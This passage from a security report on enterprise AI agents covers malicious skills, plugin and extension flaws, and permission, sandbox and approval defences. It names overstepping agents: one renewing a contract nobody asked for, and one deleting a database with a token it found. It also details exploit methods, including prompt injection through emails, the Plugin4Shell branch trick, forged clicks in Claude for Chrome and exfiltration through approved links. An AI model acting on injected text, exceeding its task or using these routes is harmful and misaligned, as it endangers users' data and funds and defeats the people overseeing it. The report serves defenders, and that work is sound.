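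AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. The method is easier to verify, since Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found the file still available in late September. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch content from outside addresses.

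The repository check might not have helped either, since the skill was part of a large and popular collection. The agent followed a page that could change at any time, even after the scanners had approved the files, so AIR did not need to hack a marketplace or deceive an expert.

Zenity's August findings suggest that criminals also wait before adding malicious code. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials, and one family of these copies reached 1.7 million downloads. Zenity itself reports dozens of malicious skills in public registries. One had more than 250,000 installs, went undetected for several months and entered the top 150 on a popular registry.

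More than 30% of the dangerous skills used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run files from an attacker's server. One replaced Anthropic's tool for creating skills without notifying the user. Another installed an unverified software package, which led Zenity to hundreds of empty packages with names similar to real ones. Attackers could add malicious code to these later and wait for a person or agent to mistype a name.

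The install counts call for some caution. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download figures, and an automated system may install the same skill many times. Another reason for caution is that Zenity sells protection for agents. Even so, a high position in a registry is poor evidence that a skill is safe. After Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh in February, a company might reasonably have concluded that popular skills were safe.

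### Harmless skills that combine badly

Even a perfect check of each skill would leave some risk, because an agent may combine several in one task. For example, the invoice agent might have one skill that gathers suppliers' bank details into a spreadsheet and another that shares spreadsheets through a public link. Each skill works as described, but an agent that uses both to "send the supplier list to the auditors" could publish every supplier's account number.

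Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, searched for such combinations systematically. Their system started with a harmful outcome, split it into two sets of abilities, and searched public marketplaces for a harmless skill to match each set. It then ran the two skills together in a sandbox to see whether the outcome occurred. Some pairs of unmodified skills produced it. When a pair did not, the system made small changes to the skills' instructions, keeping only versions that still passed a security check on their own.

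The attacker in these experiments chooses the skills and writes the agent's task. Someone with that much control over a company's agent would already have easier ways to do harm. A more realistic danger is that an employee installs both skills for good reasons, and an injected instruction in an email then makes the agent use them together.

Testing every combination of skills is impractical. A company with 50 skills has 1,225 possible pairs, and a marketplace with 30,000 has about 450 million. Limiting what the agent can do, whichever skills it uses, is more practical. For example, a company could block public links to any file that contains bank details.

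### Why most alerts are false

Like email detectors, skill scanners produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 30,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious, which is the one-in-300 share that ESET reported. Suppose also that a scanner detects 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

The scanner catches 90 of the 100 malicious skills, but it also flags 1,495 (5%) of the 29,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive 1,585 alerts, of which only 5.7% are for malicious skills.

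The table compares this scanner with two others. One has a tenth of this scanner's false-alarm rate. The rates for the other come from the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built to test their own scanner.

| Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 1,495 | 5.7% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90 | 150 | 38% |
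| 95% | 24% | 95 | About 7,200 | 1.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report that their scanner detected 95.2% of malicious skills and that 80.2% of its alerts were correct. The test set contained 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, so the scanner must have flagged about 28 of the harmless ones, or 24%. At that rate, scanning the marketplace would produce about 75 false alerts for each true one, though the real ratio could be lower if the harmless skills in the test were harder to judge than average. Buyers should still ask a scanner's vendor for its false-alarm rate on ordinary skills, because the share of correct alerts depends on the proportion of malicious skills in the test.

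Small tests can also make a scanner look better than it is. Snyk's critical-level detectors flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh. A scanner with a 3% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 harmless skills. In the marketplace of 30,000 skills, it would raise about 900 false alarms.

People then have to review the alerts. Liu, Wang and colleagues spent two person-months labelling 500 skills by hand, and at that pace 1,585 alerts would take more than six. A quick security review needs less care than labelling research data, so it should take less time. But a marketplace that grows by thousands of skills a week would still need a permanent team. Reviewers who see about 17 harmless skills for every malicious one may also start clearing alerts without reading them closely.

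### Remedies and their costs

A single company has far fewer skills to check. If it considers 60 new skills in a year, a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about three, and someone can read all 60. Trail of Bits therefore advises organisations to keep their own catalogue of approved skills and to avoid public marketplaces for agents in sensitive roles. It adds that Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to users of Claude Cowork and its web service.

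Maintaining an approved catalogue takes reviewers' time and slows access to new tools. If approval takes weeks, employees may install skills on their own, and the catalogue will protect only those who follow the rules. Expert Insights reports that most security teams don't know which skills their employees are running, so they usually need to find out first. Hoppe prefers that people write their own skills. This removes the risk of a hostile author and is practical for a one-page set of instructions, but it is expensive for a skill that connects to a complicated outside system.

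A company can also require skills to be digitally signed. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a code from the skill's files, and the agent's software uses a matching public key to check that this publisher signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. This would stop an attacker who takes over an abandoned repository but lacks the original owner's key. It would not stop a publisher who is dishonest from the start, and AIR could have legitimately signed its skill. Publishers also have to protect their keys, and somebody has to decide which keys to trust. Signatures also don't protect against bugs in the agent product, such as the Plugin4Shell flaw.

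Declared permissions could limit the damage from a skill that passes review. The skill's developer lists what it needs, such as reading PDF files, and the software refuses everything else. Liu, Wang and colleagues call for a system of this kind. The list alone doesn't restrict the skill, so the company also needs a sandbox or similar control that blocks undeclared actions.

The main obstacle is that most existing declarations are wrong. Some of the mismatches Unit 42 found are permissions that a skill lists but never uses, which would cause no trouble. Many others involve undeclared actions, and those skills would stop working until their authors corrected the lists. A company could begin with the categories where mismatches are most often hostile. Unit 42 classed 56% of credential mismatches as hostile, but only 10% of file mismatches. Permissions also have the limits described earlier,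 since a skill that legitimately needs both contracts and internet access could still send the contracts to the wrong place.

Skills can change after approval, so they need to be re-checked. A company can pin a skill so that agents use one exact version until a reviewer accepts the next, but security fixes then have to wait for review too. Automated checks add little to the delay. SKILLLITE, a scanner that Ou and colleagues designed to run on a company's own computers, takes about 27 seconds per skill, so it could re-scan a catalogue of 200 in an hour and a half. Human review of whatever it flags takes longer.

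Pinning would not have stopped AIR, because the skill's files never changed. The catalogue would also need a rule that skills contain everything they use, or that agents can fetch outside content only from approved addresses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend self-contained skills for this reason, with all updates going through the marketplace. Requiring self-contained skills excludes some convenient ones, including any that depend on documentation their authors revise every week. The invoice agent would lose little, because its job changes slowly and it needs only a few skills.

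Snyk's researchers recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. On ClawHub in February, this would have delayed 534 of the 3,984 skills. These included all 76 confirmed malicious skills, but the other 458 had not been shown to be malicious.

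## Software vulnerabilities in agent products

A company that approves every skill and plugin still depends on the program that installs and runs them, which has bugs like any other software. When the vendor fixes a bug, everyone who installs the update is protected from it. Prompt injection cannot be fixed this way because the model is designed to follow instructions in text.

### How bugs and injections combine

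*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes two kinds of attack on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read and act on websites where the user is signed in. ShadowPrompt, disclosed in March 2026, let any website send the extension a prompt as though the user had typed it. The extension trusted every address ending in claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted another company's component with a flaw that let attackers run scripts there. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in version 1.0.41. PleaseFix, presented at Black Hat USA 2026, instead used instructions in an email. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the instructions made Claude leak messages, share the user's Google Drive and take over accounts.

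The March fix closed a route open to any website, so Borah, who works for the security company Akto, goes too far in saying that the year's patches brought "no reduction in exposure". But the patched extension had as much access to the user's accounts as before, so the next successful attack could do as much harm.

The two weaknesses can also work together. An outsider often can't exploit a bug in desktop software because someone at the computer has to run a certain command or open a certain file. An agent routinely does both, and an attacker can use injected text to influence which command or file it chooses. After a packaging mistake exposed Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026, Phoenix Security found three bugs in the product that could be exploited this way. In each, the program built an operating system command by pasting text into it, the same mistake that makes SQL injection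 possible. A patch that keeps the text separate prevents an attacker's words from running as a command, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

The security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 related flaws, which he called IDEsaster, in AI code editors and extensions including GitHub Copilot and Cursor. According to SC Media, the makers had overlooked threats from the underlying editor, whose features attackers could use against the user through prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) reported a Claude Code flaw that let attackers use injected text to reach secrets on a build server, much as in the GitHub cases.

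Some attacks are harder to classify as software vulnerabilities. Researchers at the AI Now Institute hid instructions across the files of an open-source library. A user only had to ask an agent to assess the library's code, and the agent ran the attacker's program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the researchers consider the problem architectural, because the agent decides for itself what is safe to run. If they are right, no single patch will end it, because the check that failed was the model's own judgement rather than code that a vendor can correct.

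### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026 AIR, the firm behind the brand-landingpage test, published a bug that undermined a standard protection against plugins that turn hostile after review. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* covers Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four could install plugins that a marketplace had pinned to a reviewed version, and none confirmed that it had received that version. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack works like this:

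1. A reviewer approves a plugin, and the marketplace records the commit hash of the approved code, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot.
2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch, or separate line of development, with that same string as its name. The branch contains different code.
3. The agent asks git for the string. Git finds both a snapshot and a branch that match, and picks the branch.
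4. The agent installs the branch's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

Gemini CLI had a similar flaw involving a different branch name. According to Constantin (2026) in *Plugin4Shell*, the missing check takes one line, which compares the fetched code's hash with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click". Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on someone's computer. The attacker would need control of the repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over the project.

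AIR, which sells a managed marketplace, also says that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but its own account suggests the danger was more limited. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so users of Claude Code, Codex or Copilot whose plugins all came from GitHub were probably safe. This rule does not stop the version of the attack that targets Gemini CLI. AIR built demonstrations of the attack in May, but there is no public report of anyone using it against real users.

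Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September.

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, 16 June | Nine release notes, none of which mentions the flaw |
| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0, verified by AIR on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about the check |
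| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

According to GitHub's documentation, changes to a repository's branches did not affect a pinned plugin. In November GitHub gave administrators a setting that requires Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. The setting gives a company more control over sources, but it does not verify the plugins' code, and it makes the company more dependent on the pin.

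### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In spring 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome that it named ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted instructions from any script running on the claude.ai website, without checking whose script it was. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore tell Claude to do anything the user could. In May Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

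The security company Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those tasks. A task begins when the user clicks a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers label each click to show whether a person or a script produced it, but Claude for Chrome did not check the label, so another extension could forge the click with six lines of code. Anthropic's fix had changed which tasks could be requested but not who could request them, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026).

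By default, Claude asks the user to approve a task before it reads anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode. The rating rises to 9.6 if the user has turned on "Act without asking", because the approval box was the last barrier and without it the task runs silently.

The forged click gives an attacker less control than ClaudeBleed did, since Anthropic wrote the nine tasks. But an attacker could combine it with a prompt injection. EchoLeak worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question, whereas a forged click could make Claude open the inbox and read the attacker's email at once.

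Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the company was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found the faulty code still there eight versions later. There was no patch as of 14 July. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported that the extension left beta in late August. Borah wrote in September that ClaudeBleed was closed, but the only fix he named was a partial one that researchers had bypassed within a day. He did not discuss the forged click.

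Another flaw, disclosed in November, shows that an approval box can fail too. Dispatch is a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Weizman found in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch also accepted tasks from the claude.ai website, so a browser extension that could run scripts there could send tasks as the user. In his test, the extension asked Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. Claude did not proceed at first, but did after a follow-up message written as if by the user. The approval requests appeared in the web page, which the extension controlled, so it clicked "Allow" itself. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware.

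Dispatch lacked a separate place to approve tasks, one that the party requesting them could not reach. Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate, and told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). The researchers say two other Claude features have the same design but have not published tests of them. Like Manifold, they reported no real attacks.

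### Project files that run commands

Developers routinely download projects written by strangers, and a coding agent that opens one reads other files as well as the source code. *Beyond source code*, a Google report (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), sorts the relevant files by whether they run commands, instruct the agent, connect it to other services or extend it. A settings file that runs commands may start a build tool as soon as someone opens the project folder. This saves time, but a malicious project can use the same feature to run harmful code when a developer opens it.

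Agents and editors usually deal with this by asking whether the user trusts the folder. In 2026 researchers found several ways around the question.

| Flaw | What happens | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| TrustFall (May) | A downloaded project runs code after one keypress, or after none on a build server | A clear warning, and consistent limits on what a project's settings may control |
| GhostApproval (July) | A file in the project is really a link to a file elsewhere, which the agent then changes | Finding where the link leads before asking for approval |
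| GitSpawn (September) | The agent's routine git checks at start-up run a program chosen by the project | Treating the project's git settings as untrusted |

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* traces part of the problem to a change that weakened Claude Code's trust warning. It also covers Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. The security company Wiz found GhostApproval, which relies on symbolic links, a decades-old feature of Unix. It affected six coding assistants, according to Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, describes GitSpawn as a problem in many agents. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, found that opening a project could also trigger an attack in Cursor CLI, Amazon's Kiro, the Codex desktop app and Gemini CLI.

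These were demonstrations, but criminals also use project files in attacks. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a folder posing as a coding challenge, with a settings file that downloaded and ran hidden code when someone opened the folder in an editor. An analyst at Google's Mandiant unit confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers. The code resembled that used in campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that target IT workers. No security product detected the file for several days after it reached VirusTotal in March.

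Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads through software packages, has added commands to the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code. The commands run whenever a Claude Code session starts or the project folder is opened in VS Code, and they remain after the victim removes the infected package.

Neither of these attacks relied on a bug, because the products ran the commands as designed. A vendor can patch GhostApproval, but stopping the fake coding challenge would require restricting a feature that legitimate projects use. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that companies define which files of this kind a project may contain and review every change to them.

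### MCP components and self-hosted agents

A flaw in the software that connects an agent to its tools can give an attacker control before the model has read anything. The program mcp-remote connects agents on a user's computer to MCP servers elsewhere. If a server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of its login page. According to the official record of CVE-2025-6514, a hostile server could send a crafted address that made the user's computer run commands. The program did not check that the address was an ordinary web address before passing it to the operating system. The security company JFrog found and demonstrated the flaw, which was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity and fixed in version 0.1.16.

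OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, had a flaw in its web control page. According to the record of CVE-2026-25253, the page read a server address from the link the user had opened, connected to that server without asking, and sent it the user's access token. An attacker could therefore steal the token with a link that contained the address of the attacker's own server. OpenClaw should have confirmed that the server belonged to the user before sending the token. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and was fixed in version 2026.1.29.

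People run OpenClaw and mcp-remote on their own computers, so each owner has to install the update. If an employee set up the agent without telling anyone, the security team won't know there is anything to update.

The operator of a remote MCP server can change it without the customer doing anything. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can pin a server's address but not what the server returns. Even a correct fix for Plugin4Shell therefore protects only the files that come with the plugin.

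### What security teams have to manage

Agent products change quickly. Claude for Chrome went through eight versions in the seven weeks after Manifold's report. GitHub publishes Copilot changes weekly, and its round-up for the week of 9 November included two new models and a new VS Code release (GitHub, 2026). A company that tests each version for a month before installing it would always be several versions behind, and might lack fixes for flaws that are already public.

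Automatic updates solve this for the agent but can spread a hostile plugin, as Plugin4Shell showed. A sensible compromise is to update the agent automatically and pin plugins to a reviewed version. The agent has to be updated first, because the pin is only reliable if the agent is new enough to verify it.

A security team that relies on CVE numbers and advisories may not hear about a flaw or its fix, as with the coding agents that published their own keys. The flaws in mcp-remote and OpenClaw have CVE numbers. Plugin4Shell still had no CVE number on 18 September, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. The Hacker News found neither a CVE number nor an advisory for the forged click in July, so software that checks company computers against the CVE list would not have warned about an old copy of Claude Code.

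Anthropic may have had a good reason to stay quiet in June, since describing its fix could have helped attackers target the other three agents. That reason no longer applied once AIR published the details in September. Until vendors register such flaws consistently, a company can set its own minimum versions, such as 2.1.179 for Claude Code and 0.146.0 for Codex, and block anything older. It has to follow security news to keep those minimums current.

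Vendors also disagree about which problems are theirs to fix. Wiz reported GhostApproval to all six vendors, and ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high or critical and fixed it. According to Phoenix Security, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code deliberately does not ask whether to trust a folder when it runs unattended. This is partly reasonable, because nobody is present to answer, but the product could refuse to run the project's commands instead. Since it does not, the customer has to make sure that unattended agents open only trusted code.

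Company policy may not cover every account either. Weizman's firm, Forever Security, has seen personal Claude accounts on its customers' work computers with Dispatch set to accept tasks from other devices. In principle, a malicious extension on an employee's home computer could run commands on the work computer, although the firm tested the attack only on a single machine. To prevent this, a company would have to control which agent versions employees install on its computers and which accounts they use with them.

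## Scoped permissions, agent identities and sandboxes

A company can limit the harm from a hijacked or mistaken agent by checking each of the agent's requests, confining the program it runs in, and asking a person to approve the riskiest actions.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to process the morning's invoices. If the company follows OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, each payment goes through these steps:

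1. The agent's software proves its identity to the company's systems. The agent has its own identity and does not sign in as the clerk.
2. An identity service issues a task token, which names the agent, the clerk and what the task allows.
3. To make a payment, the software exchanges the task token for a credential that works only with the payment system and soon expires.
4. The payment system checks the credential and the proposed payment, then accepts or refuses it.
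5. When the task ends, its temporary access expires.

Step 4 happens at every payment, so the agent can't pay a supplier on the strength of an approval that is out of date.

The credential names both the agent and the clerk because using either identity alone creates problems, according to a guide from Amazon's cloud business reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub. If a call carries only the agent's identity, the payment system has to trust the agent completely, and its records don't show who asked for the payment. If the agent passes on the clerk's own token unchanged, the next tool gets all of the clerk's permissions and becomes a confused deputy.

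Short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone steals them. They do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent makes payments while its credential is still valid.

### The intersection rule

The payment system and the other services can decide what to accept by a simple rule:

allowed rights = rights of the agent ∩ rights of the user ∩ rights the task needs

The symbol ∩ (intersection) means that a right is included only if it appears in every set. The table applies this rule to the invoice agent when it works for a clerk who is allowed to approve payments of up to €5,000.

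| Action | Agent's rights | Clerk's rights | Task's needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the morning's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay €4,000 to a supplier on file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay €50,000 to a supplier on file | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Export the payment history | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No | Refused |

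Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction for the agent to pay €4,800 to the attacker's account. The payment system rejects the payment because the account is not on file and the agent cannot add it. But a payment of the same amount to a supplier already on file would pass every check. A dishonest supplier, or a criminal who controls a supplier's bank account, could exploit this. If the task allows 40 payments, one for each invoice, the agent could pay out up to €200,000 in the clerk's name.

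The company could narrow the task further by having the payment system compare each payment with a purchase order that an employee entered, and refuse to pay the same order twice. An injected request could then do little more than get a genuine order paid too early. The confirmation email needs a limit too, since a supplier could plant an instruction to include a competitor's prices. If the agent can read only the contract of the supplier it is writing to, the email cannot reveal any other supplier's contract.

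The task's needs are the hardest set to define. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so the agent can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

A second model can help to spot such cases. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) gave a detector a structured profile of each agent's purpose and limits. Its score for recognising harmless-looking requests outside the agent's role rose from 8% to 76%, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The detector still makes enough errors that it is better suited to referring doubtful cases to a person than to protecting a bank account.

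When an agent starts work by itself at night, the rule is also missing one of its sets of permissions, because no user's rights limit the agent. In Microsoft's system, such an agent has whatever permissions an administrator assigned to it directly. A company should therefore restrict these permissions more tightly than those of an agent that works for a named employee.

### Rules against dangerous combinations

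Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, covers harmful changes as well as theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

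- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. The broader third property matters for invoices because an attacker who gets a false payment approved doesn't need to steal data.

Many of the tasks that businesses most want to automate need all three properties.

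| Task | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | External effect | A way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay suppliers | Invoices | Contracts and company funds | Payments | A clerk approves each payment |
| Answer customers | Emails | Customer records | Replies | Staff check each reply |
| Fix bugs reported by the public | Reports | Private code and keys | Published code | A developer reviews each change |
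| Book travel | Web pages | Personal and card details | Bookings | The traveller confirms each booking |

The invoice agent could comply in other ways, but they work less well. Limiting it to emails from known suppliers would still leave a risk, because a supplier may be dishonest or have lost control of its mailbox. Without access to contracts, the agent couldn't check the invoices.

A company can also divide the work between two sessions, one that reads the emails and enters the supplier number, invoice number and amount in a form, and another that reads only the form and pays the invoice. An attacker can still supply a false amount, but can't pass an instruction through a form that accepts only numbers. The sessions must not share memory that could carry the attacker's text from one to the other.

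Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could research a subject on the open web, then lose its outside connection before opening internal files. The connection has to stay off after that, because any injected text from the web is still in the agent's context.

These rules don't depend on how well a model resists injection, so a company can apply them without trusting a vendor's test results. They are also the same for weak and highly resistant models, which may make them stricter than some low-risk tasks need. Meta doesn't claim its rule is complete. An agent that follows it can still give an employee a false summary, and the rule doesn't address excess privileges or an agent's own mistakes, such as the PocketOS deletion.

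### Sandboxes and network limits

Permission checks govern requests to other systems, but a coding agent also runs commands on the computer where it works. Without further limits, those commands can read any file the user can. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. At PocketOS, a sandbox containing only the files for the task would have kept the agent from finding the token it used to delete the database.

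The limits have to cover everything the agent runs. Google's Antigravity coding tool refused to open certain private files, but in a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, the agent read one anyway by running an ordinary system command. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes this case and several in which data escaped through a permitted connection:

- Antigravity's browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a service that lets anyone record the requests sent to it.
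- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. An attacker could supply a key to their own Anthropic account and have the agent upload the victim's files there.
- Claude's web tool would not visit an address that the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing links.
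- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Opening such an email loaded images from outside addresses, which could contain links for downloading the user's files.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in the web tool by blocking links found on fetched pages. In general, a list of approved sites restricts an agent only as much as the most open service on it does. The invoice agent can have a short list because it needs only the mail server, the contract archive and the payment system. It also needs a limit on whom it can email, since the mail server will deliver to anyone. A research agent needs much of the web, so keeping private data out of its sandbox is usually easier than restricting the sites it can reach.

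ChatGPT has a built-in Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It began reaching personal and small-business accounts in June 2026. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong, and the mode disables some useful features. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at higher risk and says it is not meant for everyone.

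Coding agents combine sandboxes with approval in different ways. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the two, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). By default, it limits network access and asks the user before acting outside the sandbox. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and system command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Codex should ask less often than that, because it can act inside the sandbox without approval.

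### Human approval

OpenAI advises companies to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. These actions are hard to reverse or affect people outside the company. Approval can also be worth requiring before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

The approver needs to see what the agent will do. A box asking whether the agent may "use the payment tool" gives a clerk no basis for a decision. A better one would show that the agent is about to pay €4,800 to a named supplier, that the purchase order was for €480, and that the supplier's bank account changed yesterday. Ordinary software should take these details from the tool call and the company's records, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description. The box also has to appear where the party making the request can't click it, a safeguard that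 Claude's Dispatch feature lacked.

Even a clear permission prompt fails if users stop reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users read them. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

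The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. The exact rate may not apply to a finance department, but the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for permission less often. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people do seem to read them.

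A company can ask for human approval less often by setting conditions in advance. For example, the payment system could pay automatically when an invoice matches its purchase order, the amount is below €500 and the supplier's bank account has not changed for a year. If 36 of 40 invoices meet these conditions, the clerk has to read only four.

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Adding the testers' own refusals would have raised that total by only six. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August, but enterprise customers still had to opt in.

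In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model. The test is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a similar automatic reviewer in Codex cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

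Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission requests but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package if a project's instructions present the installation as a normal step in running the tests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For such actions, a firm limit in the payment system or database is safer than review by a classifier or a person.

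### What standards and cloud providers offer

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules for connections between agents and tools, dated 28 July. Supporting them is optional. A remote server that supports them must check that each token names it as the intended recipient, and must not pass the token on to another service. This prevents a poorly protected tool from reusing the clerk's token elsewhere. Servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer instead take their credentials from the software environment, where the three coding agents on GitHub found the keys they published.

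The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends least privilege but does not require it. A server should state which permissions an operation needs. If it doesn't, the agent's software asks for every permission on the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. When a later operation needs more, the software requests a new token that combines the old permissions with the new ones. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that keeping earlier permissions supports long tasks whose needs change. But this practice also means an agent's access tends to grow as it works.

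*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that an MCP extension for companies had become stable in June. Employees sign in once, and the company decides centrally which MCP servers they can use. The company can also withdraw that access without visiting each application, according to Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's guide warns that stopping an agent may not cancel tokens that other services already hold, so a security team should test what withdrawing access stops.

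The three largest cloud providers now give agents their own identities. Microsoft's product, Entra Agent ID, is generally available and can also manage agents that run on competitors' platforms. It records a sponsor responsible for each agent and can transfer that role when the sponsor leaves. Administrators can block sign-ins by agents that appear risky. However, according to Entra Diff, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a policy aimed at an agent does not cover calls the agent makes on a user's behalf. Microsoft's system applies the user's policies to those calls, so a company needs rules for both agents and users.

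Google Cloud gives each agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and ties the agent's tokens to the environment where it runs, so stolen tokens don't work elsewhere. An administrator can also limit which resources an agent can reach, whatever its other permissions allow. This limit directly defines the agent's set in the intersection rule.

Amazon Web Services added the exchange in step 3 to its agent platform in April, according to its announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). The new token carries both identities and works only for the service the agent is calling. A separate policy feature checks each tool call before it runs. The technical blog Barking Iguana points out that without such a policy, an agent with a verified identity can still use everything its credentials allow.

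### Old systems and unpredictable tasks

Many older business systems don't support narrow permissions. If an accounting system has a single permission for changing anything, a token that lets an agent pay an invoice also lets it edit a supplier's bank details. A company can put a gateway in front of the system. The gateway holds the broad credential and offers the agent only one function, such as paying an approved order. This works only if the agent has no other route to the system, and the gateway becomes a valuable target for attackers.

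Newer products also have gaps. TrueFoundry's gateway for AI systems does not accept temporary access keys for tool servers running on AWS, so the company tells customers who connect to one to create a long-lived key. The key can only call that server, which limits the harm if it leaks.

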